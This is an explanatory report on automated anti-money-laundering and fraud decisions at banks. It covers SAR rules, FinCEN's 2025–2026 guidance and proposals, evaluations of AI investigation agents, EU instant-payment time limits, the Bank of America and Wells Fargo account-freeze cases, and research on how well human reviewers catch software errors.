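In *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, a customer claimed losses of more than $300 million after the bank delayed four transfers in 2006 and 2007 because it suspected money laundering. In 2010 the Court of Appeal ruled that the bank had to prove at trial that it had held this suspicion. The suspicion had to be genuine but not necessarily reasonable. The bank won in 2012, when the High Court accepted that its reporting officer had suspected money laundering. If software had stopped the transfers and filed the reports by itself, the bank would have had no officer to testify that they had suspected money laundering, and its defence would probably have been harder.

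The two countries differ less on the duty to report. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people working in banks and other regulated businesses commit an offence if they know or suspect laundering, or have reasonable grounds to, and fail to report it. An alert might supply those grounds even if nobody has formed a suspicion. So an English bank, like an American one, can have a duty to report because of what its computers hold. It needs somebody's actual suspicion mainly when it relies on that suspicion to refuse a customer's instructions. Data protection law may also require human intervention, but that is a separate question.

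### The October 2025 guidance

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to four frequently asked questions about SARs, two of which bear directly on automation. Under the first, a bank does not have to file a SAR just because transactions are at or near the $10,000 limit. It must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer was trying to avoid the limit.

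This seems to conflict with the 2019 letter, but the two can be reconciled. The OCC had said that a series of deposits just under the limit *may* give reason to suspect structuring, which is consistent with the later answer that it does not always do so. Software that reports every such series will therefore file some reports that the law does not require. A bank may still prefer this, because the extra reports cost it almost nothing and it could be fined for missing a required one.

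Another answer says that banks need not document a decision *not* to file, and that a short note will usually do if they choose to. The remaining two answers concern customers whom a bank has already reported. The bank need not separately review whether the activity has continued and may rely on its ordinary monitoring, and the guidance sets out a timetable for follow-up reports. In *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a rule proposed the following April, FinCEN explained that the purpose was to keep banks from spending resources on work that gives law enforcement nothing it needs. That is sensible for the thousands of alerts that analysts dismiss at a glance, but an automatic closure with no stated reason is hard to reconstruct later, especially if the bank has since replaced the model that made it.

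### Two kinds of automatic mistake

When software files a needless report, the caterer's name, employment and deposits go into a government database that investigators can search for years. Like any SAR, the report is secret, so she cannot contest it. Her bank also has the SAR on file, so her next alert will go to an investigator who knows about it.

The bank may ask her about the deposits first, despite the secrecy rules. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's newsletter, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), FinCEN and the banking regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or where the money came from. They may also tell a customer that a delay or closure may relate to suspected fraud. They may not disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal one. An investigator could therefore call the caterer and ask about her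 weekend weddings without tipping her off, but the automatic process does not make such calls.

Wrongly closing an alert harms people other than the customer, and the bank's records count the alert as a false positive. If the bank later trains a model on those records, the model learns to treat similar cases as harmless and closes more of them.

The checks in the OCC letter would not catch this, because staff sample the reports that the software has *filed*, to see whether they lack information. A bank that also closes alerts automatically needs a separate sample of the closed ones, and it has to be larger than managers might expect. Suppose that software closes 10,000 alerts a year, 50 of them (0.5 per cent) wrongly. A random sample of 100 closed alerts has a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) of containing none of those 50. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the bank would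 have to sample about 600, and the people reading them would have to recognise it. Finding no errors in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that automatic closure is safe.

### What AI agents now do

The software in the 2019 letter filled in a template. Newer systems use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to collect evidence and write about it. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that divides the work among several agents:

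1. A data program collects the transactions, customer records and risk signals behind an alert and puts them in a standard form.
2. A privacy filter masks names and other confidential details before anything goes to an outside language model.
3. A classifier estimates which crimes the evidence fits, such as a romance scam or the exploitation of an elderly customer, and attaches a confidence score to each.
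4. A planning agent uses those scores to choose specialist agents. One looks at the speed and volume of payments, for example, another at the countries involved and another at the text of messages. A further agent searches news reports and sanctions lists.
5. A writing agent turns the findings into a draft narrative, with the masked details restored.
6. A checking agent compares the amounts, dates and identities in the draft with the original data and flags anything that does not match.
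7. An investigator corrects and completes the draft, and the system keeps the corrections for use in later ones.

The labour is divided this way because general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 failed on complicated cases when Naik and colleagues gave them raw case data directly. Their drafts were good for simple cases, but in complicated ones the models invented transactions and contacts, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

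This is a human-in-the-loop design, but the investigator enters only after the agents have chosen a theory of the crime and gathered the evidence that bears on it. If the classifier mislabels a fraud victim as a willing accomplice, the planner may never call the specialist agent whose findings would have corrected the mistake. The checking agent works from the same findings, so it could pass a draft whose details are all accurate but whose conclusion about the customer is wrong. An investigator who only edits the text would be unlikely to notice the error.

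### Which tests bear on the decision

In the evaluation of Co-Investigator AI, six investigators at a financial technology company rated the system's draft reports from 1 to 5, and the paper converted the average scores into percentages. Completeness scored 3.52, or 70 per cent, and efficiency scored 3.06, or 61 per cent. The conclusion presents the efficiency score as a saving of around 61 per cent of investigators' time, but nobody timed the investigators. A score of 3.06 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, and by the same conversion a draft with the lowest possible rating would save 20 per cent. The ratings suggest that experienced investigators found the drafts usable but incomplete. They cannot show whether the system can identify cases that should not be reported, because every case ended in a draft.

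The triage study by Torres and colleagues does test a decision, because its system must choose whether to dismiss an alert, monitor the customer or escalate. The system first retrieves evidence about the customer, the transactions and the bank's policies. A language model then recommends an action and must cite evidence for each important claim. A verifier sends the answer back if a citation does not exist or a figure is wrong. Finally, the system changes or removes a key fact to test whether the recommendation and its explanation change accordingly. For example, if the model's stated reason for escalating is a payment to a risky company, removing that payment should change its answer.

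The paper reports precision (the share of escalated alerts that were truly suspicious) and recall (the share of suspicious alerts that the method escalated). For every 100 suspicious alerts, the published rates work out as follows:

| Method | Suspicious alerts escalated | Suspicious alerts not escalated | Innocent alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78 | 22 | 355 |
| Conventional machine learning | 66 | 34 | 91 |
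| Machine learning on the transaction network | 71 | 29 | 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | 40 | 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | 27 | 76 |
| Full system | 75 | 25 | 67 |

The full system sends far fewer innocent customers for investigation than simple rules do, but it misses slightly more suspicious ones. If a bank closed every alert the system did not escalate, it would close a quarter of the suspicious alerts. That may be tolerable in a tool that sorts an analyst's queue, but the system looks like a poor basis for automatic closure. The language model working alone was worse at finding suspicious alerts than any other method in the comparison.

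Evidence improved the explanations more than the decisions. In the lone model's output, 62 per cent of citations pointed to evidence that existed, against 98 per cent for the full system, and the rate of invented policies fell from 14 to 2 per cent. When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the full system adjusted its reasoning properly 76 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it had apparently cited evidence it did not rely on, which matters to an analyst who approves a closure because the stated reasons look sound.

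The study used only artificial data. Its main dataset holds 20,000 synthetic alerts, generated from a statistical model of the confidential records of Spar Nord, a Danish bank. The data had no labels for the three decisions, so Torres and colleagues labelled suspicious alerts "escalate" and clearly normal ones "dismiss", and used a score band or a preset threshold to decide which borderline cases to label "monitor". The study therefore tests how well a system recovers these labels, which is only part of what an analyst does.

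*AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also used real crimes but set its agent a different task. It covered 24 cryptocurrency cases from 2018 to 2025, with about 5 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger. The agent received a few transfers known to belong to a case. It could then look up accounts, search for transfers and test whether one payment had been split or swapped into another currency. It had up to 50 rounds to choose which leads to follow, and then submitted a list of the transfers it classed as connected. Fu and colleagues compared this list with annotations from earlier studies of the same cases.

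The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 81 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall. The 85 per cent given in the paper's summary is the share of relevant transfers that appeared anywhere in the agent's search results, including those it left off its list. Some of the omissions were harmless. In one case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers it left out had a value of zero.

The averages count each case equally, which hides the most serious failure. In the three largest cases, Upbit, PlusToken and Bybit, the agent found less than 2 per cent of the relevant transfers. Those cases contain about 98 per cent of the relevant transfers in the benchmark, and across the whole benchmark the agent found fewer than one in fifty. The transfers it submitted were usually correct, but it stopped with most of the network unexplored, so a reader who saw only its list might think the investigation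 was finished.

The agent made the opposite error in two smaller cases. In one, labelled ATO, it found all 51 relevant transfers but submitted 333, and fewer than 1% of the addresses it named appear in the annotations. The annotations may be incomplete, but in a live investigation such a list would cast suspicion on many people unconnected to the case.

The choice of model also greatly affected how many relevant transfers made the final list. Fu and colleagues ran four OpenAI models on the Bybit case, and all four were between 87 and 95 per cent precise. GPT-6 Astra's final list included 52 per cent of the relevant transfers it had seen, while each of the other three models included less than 5 per cent. A bank that changed models and checked only precision would not notice if the new model left out many more relevant transfers.

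AMLBench thus tests investigative decisions, such as which account to look at next and when to stop, but not a bank's decision about an alert, because the agent already knows that a crime has taken place. Of the three studies, only the one by Torres and colleagues examines whether an alert deserves attention, and it uses no real alerts. None of the three provides good evidence that an agent can safely close alerts or file reports alone. The fraud agent described earlier is a reason for caution, because it could have escalated any of 60 cases but never did.

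### FinCEN's 2026 proposal

American policy is nonetheless moving towards more use of AI. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed to rewrite the rules for banks' anti-laundering programmes. It "strongly" encourages responsible use of new tools, such as machine learning and generative AI, but would not require any particular technology and accepts that new tools may not suit smaller institutions. Under the proposal, a bank that experiments responsibly would face no added risk of serious regulatory action solely because it had used new technology.

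Using AI could also help a bank avoid enforcement action. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the bureau's director would consider whether a bank uses innovative tools such as AI that demonstrate the effectiveness of its programme when deciding whether to act against it. Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a law firm's analysis, describes this as an intended incentive. Because the tools must demonstrate effectiveness, buying an AI system should not be enough to earn this credit.

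The fact sheet mentions no requirement that a person review an alert or a report. A programme must have internal policies and controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States and staff training. People therefore have to design, run and test the programme, but software could still decide individual cases. The independent testers would be the natural people to examine closed alerts, though FinCEN wants them to use objective criteria and not substitute their own judgment for the bank's.

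The proposal would also affect how regulators respond when automation goes wrong. Once a bank had a properly designed programme, regulators would generally take serious action only over "significant or systemic" failures to carry it out. A single wrong closure would not qualify, but a model that wrongly closed the same kind of alert thousands of times well might, since FinCEN's examples of serious failure include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions. FinCEN also shares some of the industry's concern that the banking regulators' guidance on managing model risk is too burdensome and poorly suited to this work. If regulators relaxed that guidance while encouraging banks to adopt AI, banks would use more models to make decisions and have fewer established ways to check them.

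FinCEN warns that banks should not automatically dismiss patterns consistent with structuring as having little value to law enforcement without first considering whether they are linked to other crimes, such as drug trafficking. The warning is about how banks set their priorities and does not forbid automatic closure. Still, a bank would find it hard to defend software that closed every structuring alert just because the amounts were small.

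None of this is law yet. FinCEN (2026) took public comments until 9 June, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other banking regulators in April, proposed a matching rule in July. Morrison Foerster still described the banking regulators' rules as proposals on 26 October. Paul, Weiss notes that FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the bureau issued a final version, so on that timetable it could not apply before late October 2027.

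## Blocking payments and freezing accounts automatically

Unlike an unnecessary report, a block stops a caterer from paying her waiters, and software often has to impose it before anyone could read the case. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant transfers in euros at any time, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) gives them ten seconds to complete each one.

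### What fits into ten seconds

When the payer's bank receives the order, it checks that the payment can go ahead and that the payer has enough money, reserves the amount and sends the payment on. Within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, the payee's bank must credit the payee and confirm that it has done so. If no confirmation arrives in time, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account to its earlier state.

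Any fraud check has to fit within those seconds, along with the messages between the banks. In the Pix simulation described earlier, an analyst took about six minutes over a typical case, 36 times the total time allowed. If a bank required a person to approve suspicious transfers, those transfers would fail.

Card payments leave even less time. The shop's terminal sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the answer normally comes back within a second or two. If the bank doesn't reply, the network can often approve or decline the payment under rules the bank set in advance. Card payments are easier to undo than instant transfers, because the shop receives its money later and the cardholder can dispute the charge. An instant transfer is usually final once it arrives, so a missed fraud costs more.

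### Sanctions checks without a waiting payment

Banks used to face the same time limit in sanctions screening. Their software compared the payer and payee of each transfer with the EU's lists of people whose assets are frozen, and it flagged a very large number of transfers. Most of these did not involve a listed person, but nobody could establish that within seconds, so the banks rejected the flagged instant payments. Someone who shared a name with a listed person could have one payment after another refused without any analyst checking their date of birth against the listed person's.

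The EU dealt with this by having banks check their customers instead of each instant payment. Each bank must now compare its own customers with the lists at least once a day, and again as soon as a new listing takes effect. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the regulation also forbids banks to screen individual instant payments against those lists. Every payer and payee is some bank's customer, so a bank still checks each name, but without holding up a payment. An analyst can spend an hour on a possible match and doesn't have to review it again for each payment.

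The arrangement depends on every other bank checking its own customers properly. It covers only EU asset freezes and bans on making funds available to listed people. A bank that screens individual payments against American sanctions, for example, must still tell a listed person from a namesake within ten seconds.

### Rules that buy time

The EU regulation gives payers some time to think before the time limit for the transfer starts. The payer's bank must check whether the payee's name matches the account number, and warn the payer of a mismatch before they authorise the transfer. Customers can also ask for a limit on the amount they can send instantly, and the bank must refuse anything above it. In both cases the payer does the job of the human reviewer. This works well against a mistyped account number, but probably less well against a scammer on the phone telling the payer to ignore the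 warning.

British transfers usually arrive within seconds, but the law lets banks delay suspicious ones. Under the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024, in force since 30 October 2024, a bank may delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order, instead of the usual next business day. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer brought about the payment by fraud or dishonesty, and it must need the extra time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless that would be unlawful. It must also pay any interest or charges the delay causes.

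A British bank can let software hold a payment while an analyst calls the customer. The bank must have reasonable grounds for the hold, and a high fraud score might meet that test before anyone has looked at the payment. A bank that held every payment with a moderately unusual score would find it harder to argue that it had reasonable grounds.

A delay also needs a rule for what happens when it ends. In Brazil's Pix system, a held payment goes through if no analyst reviews it in time, so understaffing helps fraudsters. In the EU, a transfer is cancelled if it isn't confirmed in time, so slow checks harm honest payers.

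The EU is preparing wider rules on fraud in a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the agreed text requires banks to monitor instant transfers in real time and links failure to do so to customer refunds. Most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028. According to Finologee, a software vendor, the payee's bank could also withhold money and send it back if the bank has "objectively justified reasons to suspect" fraud. A mismatched name would not be enough on its own.

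### Declined payments, blocks and freezes

Banks use "block" and "freeze" loosely. The important questions for the customer are how much money they cannot access and who can release it.

| Measure | What the customer cannot use | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Declined payment | The money for that purchase, by that route | The customer tries again or pays another way |
| Hold on a deposit | The money from that deposit | The bank accepts the deposit, or the hold expires |
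| Temporary block on a card or account | All the money | The customer proves their identity |
| Full freeze | All the money | The bank or an authority decides to lift it |

If software declines the caterer's card at a wholesaler, she can use another one. A temporary block is worse, but she can lift it within minutes if the bank gives her a working way to prove her identity. Software can therefore correct many of its own mistakes without an investigator. An identity check only helps when the bank doubts who is making the payment, as with a stolen card. A money launderer can prove their identity as easily as anyone else, so a bank that suspects laundering learns little by checking it.

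A full freeze leaves the customer waiting for somebody else's decision. If the bank has not assigned anyone to make it, the freeze can last indefinitely.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

Bank of America used freezes and then blocks on people who received unemployment benefits on its prepaid cards. In 2020 it had contracts with 12 American states to pay benefits this way. The *Consent Order* (2022) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives the fullest account of what followed. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

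The CFPB acknowledged in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* that the bank faced two kinds of fraud. Thieves were taking money from genuine cardholders, while other criminals obtained benefits they were not entitled to and then falsely reported thefts from their cards to get more. An honest theft report could look much like a false one.

Until late September 2020, the bank investigated such reports. Staff might compare the location of a withdrawal with the customer's home and usual spending, look at footage from the cash machine's camera or contact the customer. Claims surged that summer, and in an internal presentation in September, the bank wrote that identifying fraud would require a "detailed review of specific accounts, which given the volume, is unmanageable".

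On 28 September it introduced an automated filter with three indicators, which the CFPB did not name. The new process had four steps:

1. A cardholder reported a payment they had not authorised.
2. Software checked the claim against the three indicators.
3. If the claim met any one of them, the bank refused it with no further investigation.
4. The bank froze the account, so the cardholder could not reach the remaining money or receive new benefits there.

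A victim who reported a theft could therefore lose the rest of their money, because the report set off the filter.

For about two months, a fault prevented the freezes from taking effect. When the bank discovered this, it froze most of the flagged accounts around 17 December. Some customers lost access to their benefits the week before Christmas because of claims they had made up to ten weeks earlier.

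Californians had particular trouble getting their accounts back. The letters refusing their claims did not mention the freeze. In December the bank began sending a second letter, but it arrived several days after the freeze, and some people never received one. The bank generally told customers to prove their identity to the state's employment department, but it had not warned the department about the filter. In July the department had about 1,400 staff for 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1 per cent of the calls it received.

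The bank made an exception for customers who complained of hardship through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media, if the complaint reached its executives. In practice, customers with frozen accounts needed influence to get a person at the bank to consider their case. Others went without benefits for weeks or months. Some missed bill payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their cars.

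On 18 March 2021 the bank replaced the freezes with blocks, which customers could lift by verifying their identity with the bank itself. It kept refusing claims based on the filter's result alone until 8 June. Over the whole period, more than 100,000 cardholders made claims that met an indicator. The bank refused about 188,000 claims from customers the CFPB classed as wrongly refused. The CFPB did not say how many fraudulent claims the filter correctly stopped, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

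The bank also ran the filter on old cases and took back more than 11,000 credits from Californians whose claims it had already investigated and paid between April and September 2020. The software overrode completed investigations, whereas people usually imagine a human reviewer correcting the software. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected these reversals only for customers who asked it to reconsider.

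### Which duties the bank broke

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, when an American customer reports an unauthorised electronic payment, the bank must investigate, decide whether there was an error and report the result within ten business days. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for some payments such as debit card purchases in shops, if it provisionally returns the money within the first ten business days. The investigation must be reasonable and include at least a review of the bank's own records about the alleged error.

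A separate law, the Consumer Financial Protection Act, bans unfair and abusive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit to customers or competition outweighs. It can be abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their own interests. The CFPB applied the two laws as follows:

| What the bank did | Duty it broke |
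|---|---|
| Refused about 188,000 claims on the filter's result alone | To investigate reasonably |
| Refused Californians' claims and froze their accounts on the same basis | To avoid unfair practices |
| Took back more than 11,000 credits it had already granted | To avoid abusive practices |
| Made Californians wait for hours on the telephone to report a theft | To avoid unfair practices |
| Finished some investigations late, or provisionally returned money late or not at all | To meet the legal deadlines |

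None of these duties expressly requires a human reviewer. The bank failed to investigate reasonably because it considered only three indicators. An AI agent that studied the records, compared locations and questioned the customer might well meet the standard. European data protection law more directly restricts decisions made without a person, as a later section explains.

The CFPB's terms for Bank of America come closer to requiring human review. The bank may not refuse a benefit cardholder's claim, or freeze the account, "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter", and it must reasonably consider all the relevant information. The terms apply only to the bank's benefit cards and might still permit a more thorough automated investigation.

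The bank paid the CFPB a $100 million penalty, and the OCC (2022) fined it another $125 million. The CFPB also expected customers to receive hundreds of millions of dollars in redress. By comparison, investigating 188,000 claims at an assumed $200 each would have cost about $38 million. The bank would also have had to investigate many fraudulent claims, and finding enough trained staff during a pandemic may have been harder than paying them. Even so, the volume seems to have been unmanageable mainly because of the staffing level the bank had chosen.

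### Wells Fargo and the choice of measure

It is less clear what part people played in account freezes at Wells Fargo. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank used software to identify accounts that appeared to have received a fraudulent deposit, such as a forged cheque. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, the bank typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers waited an average of at least two weeks for the bank to close the accounts and return their money. The freezes affected more than a million customers, and the bank agreed to pay over $160 million for them, or roughly $160 per customer. Wells Fargo also neither admitted nor denied the findings.

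In its press release, the CFPB blamed a "faulty automated filter". The order, however, describes a system that picked out accounts "for employee review", so staff apparently reviewed alerts before accounts were frozen. The order deserves more weight because it is the more careful document, but it doesn't describe how thoroughly those employees checked.

The CFPB objected mainly to the severity of the freezes. Its case summary, *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, describes them as unfair because "lesser restraints were available". For example, if the bank suspected a $900 cheque, it could have held the $900 and left the customer's wages available. The order therefore required the bank to use a hold on the deposit, or another measure short of a full freeze, whenever that was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still freeze an account if no milder measure would work.

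Adding a reviewer would not have solved this problem if the reviewer could only choose between a full freeze and doing nothing. A reviewer who correctly concluded that a cheque was forged would still have cut the customer off from their salary by freezing the account.

### The banks' case for speed

Banks can reasonably reply that slow decisions also harm people. U.S. Bank also froze unemployment benefit cards in the summer of 2020, after what it described as a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute. According to Banking Dive, the bank said that the freezes had prevented more than $375 million in fraud and that extended holds had affected only "a small portion of cardholders". The CFPB objected mostly that customers with frozen cards had no adequate way to prove their identity and regain access in time.

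UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted about £629 million stolen through payment fraud in the first half of 2025. It estimated that banks prevented a further £870 million of unauthorised fraud, in which the criminal makes the payment without the customer's consent. These totals are useful, but they come from the banks, and a lawful customer who gives up after a refused payment may look like a fraudster the bank has stopped. The totals also leave out the harm to honest customers, which nobody seems to measure on the same scale.

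The argument for acting quickly is strongest where lost money is hard to recover, as it often is with instant payments. Refund rules also give banks a reason to act quickly. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money themselves, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost.

Such rules protect victims, but they also change where a bank sets its thresholds. In the earlier payment-block example, if a refund rule doubled the bank's cost of a missed case to $20,000, the threshold for blocking without review would fall from 47 to about 31 per cent (1,850/5,900). The bank would then block more innocent customers' payments without review, unless it also had to compensate those customers for mistaken blocks.

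Regulators also penalise banks for missing crime. The CFPB sued Bank of America and two other large banks in December 2024 for allowing fraud to spread on Zelle, an American payment network. It dropped the case in March 2025, according to *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a list by the advocacy groups Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund. In October 2026 the OCC fined Bank of America $750 million, its largest penalty ever, for failures in its anti-money-laundering programme. The US Treasury put that month's penalties against the bank at more than $1.21 billion in *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*.

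*OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC found the bank had known for years that it was failing to pass potentially suspicious activity to investigators. In 2020, the bank had refused claims and frozen accounts without an investigation. Both times, it failed to get doubtful cases to somebody who could examine them, so these examples don't show that regulators punish a bank whatever it does.

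The need for speed also justifies much less automation than banks sometimes suggest. A ten-second limit is a good reason to let software refuse a transfer, but Bank of America had at least ten business days to decide each claim. It had some reason to freeze the cards at once, since a thief might otherwise have emptied them, but no comparable reason to leave them frozen for weeks without anyone reviewing the evidence.

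A bank can get most of the benefit of speed by freezing first and reviewing soon afterwards. The harm of a mistaken freeze grows with every missed bill, so a quick review limits it. A bank that reliably reviews freezes within a day can therefore justify automatic freezing in many more cases than one that leaves customers to get mistaken freezes lifted themselves.

### What remains of the orders

Several of these orders have since ended. Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January that its CFPB order had ended. The CFPB released U.S. Bank from its order that September, more than three years early, and waived any alleged failure to comply. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the OCC ended its own 2022 order over Bank of America's benefit cards.

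The CFPB's order against Bank of America, which contains the ban on refusals and freezes based only on a filter, appears to have lasted longer. It was due to run until July 2027 unless the bureau ended it sooner, and Protect Borrowers and the other groups did not include it in their list of orders terminated up to 13 July 2026.

Ending an order does not withdraw its findings. The OCC (2026) says it ends an order when the bank has complied, when the remaining terms have become outdated or irrelevant, or when the OCC has moved those terms into a new action. The bank is then free of the order's special terms, including any duty to report progress to the OCC. Those terms never applied to other banks, and the laws behind them have not changed. An American bank must still investigate a customer's claim reasonably and within the deadlines, whether or not it uses a filter.

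Enforcement has changed much more. The CFPB closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations between the end of January and the end of December 2025, in line with new priorities. Customers can sue a bank under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, and in some cases a court can award three times their losses if the bank did not investigate in good faith. But they cannot sue under the federal ban on unfair and abusive practices, which the CFPB relied on in its findings about the freezes at Bank of America and Wells Fargo. When software freezes an account and no payment is in dispute, the customer therefore depends more on regulators, or on whatever claims state law and the account contract allow.

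## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The CFPB barred Bank of America from acting on a filter's result alone. A rule like this protects customers only if the person who reviews the rest of the evidence notices when the filter is wrong. Regulators and banks usually assume reviewers will notice, but few researchers have tested this on professional financial crime investigators.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

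Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst may refuse a lawful payment because its risk score is high, or approve an odd one because its score is low. The EU's AI Act names this bias and, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to be aware of it. Knowing about the bias does not necessarily help people resist it.

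The opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it came from a machine. An analyst who has watched software flag 50 honest caterers may dismiss the next alert too, even if this caterer is laundering money. Reducing one error can increase the other. For example, if a bank warns staff against trusting the score, they will probably override it more often, including when it is right.

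Fatigue from false alerts makes analysts more likely to dismiss alerts. Fruth estimates that analysts close over 95 per cent of alerts at the first review, so someone who closed every alert unread would match those decisions over 95 per cent of the time. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looking for tools in simulated luggage scans missed 7 per cent of them when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when one bag in a hundred did. The size of this effect in reviews of bank files is unknown. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, concludes that earlier research concentrated on algorithms and compliance and did not adequately explain how trust and fatigue affect analysts.

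Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. Suppose an AI system drafts a report that accuses a caterer of structuring. The investigator checks the dates and amounts, corrects a sentence and approves the report, without asking whether weekend weddings would explain the deposits. A colleague's draft could have the same effect, so telling the investigator to distrust computers would not solve the problem.

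### The same three analysts, tested twice

The best evidence from working fraud analysts comes from two experiments at one online retailer. The retailer's software sends analysts most purchases that score between its two cut-offs. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts 1,300 real purchases from this middle band. The analysts first saw only the purchase details, then the details with the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they pointed to fraud and in green if they pointed away from it. The researchers compared three standard methods of producing these lists.

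For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with the same analysts and made it more realistic. Half the purchases in the first experiment were fraudulent, but in the second about 15 per cent were, which was the true rate. The analysts could also pass a purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Each condition had 500 purchases, and two conditions used sham explanations. One listed facts at random, and the other listed useless facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

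| Experiment | What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Frauds caught | Lawful purchases refused | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues | Details only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 s |
| | Details and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 s |
| | Score and explanation | 57–60% | 26–31% | 10–13% | 43–50 s |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Details only | 77% | 49% | 19% | 79 s |
| | Details and score | 82% | 49% | 12% | 51 s |
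| | Score and explanation | 81–83% | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 s |
| | Score and sham explanation | 81–83% | 30–39% | 10% | 56–62 s |

The score made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy to little better than chance in the first and raised it in the second. The second result deserves more weight because it rests on larger samples and a realistic fraud rate. The drop in accuracy in the first experiment, in 2021, was only just statistically significant, by a looser standard than most researchers use.

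Even the rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because when 15 per cent of purchases are fraudulent, an analyst who approves everything is right 85 per cent of the time, which is better than any condition in the table. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured the money lost through mistakes. They counted a missed fraud of $100 as a $300 loss and the refusal of a lawful $100 purchase as an $80 loss, to allow for lost customers and other later costs. Mistakes cost 9.5 per cent of the possible revenue without the score and 8.9 per cent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Approving everything would have cost roughly 13 per cent, assuming that frauds and lawful purchases were of similar value, so the analysts were worth having, but the main benefit of the score was that it saved time.

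Most of the time saved came from fewer referrals. The analysts passed 5.9 per cent of purchases to a senior colleague when they had only the details, and 2.2 per cent when they also had the score. The experiment added ten minutes for each referral, so the drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase. Referrals take a lot of time, but they are also the stage at which somebody might phone the customer.

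Explanations slowed the analysts down without clearly improving their decisions, and sham explanations worked about as well as real ones. But explanations did make the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 12 per cent of their decisions with the details alone, 24 per cent with the score, and between 27 and 36 per cent with a real explanation. If a bank asked its staff whether explanations helped, they would probably say yes.

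Both experiments have the same weaknesses. Only three people took part, though they were all the specialists the company had. They went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the extra speed. One of them found the second experiment much less stressful than real work. In neither experiment did the software decide alone, so the results cannot show whether the analysts improved on it. Most importantly, every purchase came from the band where the model was unsure, so the results show little about whether an analyst would catch a confident mistake, such as a score of 99 per cent for an honest customer.

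The measured error rates still greatly change the earlier calculation of which cases to review. Analysts who saw the score in 2022 missed about 51 per cent of frauds and refused 12 per cent of lawful purchases, whereas the example assumed 20 and 5 per cent. With the measured rates, cases are worth reviewing when their probability is between 5.6 and 25 per cent, rather than between 1.9 and 47 per cent. A laundering investigator who spends an hour on a file may well do better than someone who spends under a minute on a purchase, but comparable measurements for laundering are hard to find.

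### Investigators with language models

Language models change the reviewer's job from judging a number to judging an argument, and research on how well people do this has not kept up. Six investigators rated Co-Investigator AI's drafts, but Naik and colleagues did not plant false conclusions to see whether the investigators would reject them. The evaluation of *FAA Framework*, which automates the investigation of card fraud, has a similar gap. According to *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of this research, that evaluation covered 500 investigations and centred on whether the system recovered evidence, reasoned consistently and used computing power efficiently. The review calls for evaluations of such tools to cover automation bias and usefulness to analysts as well as accuracy.

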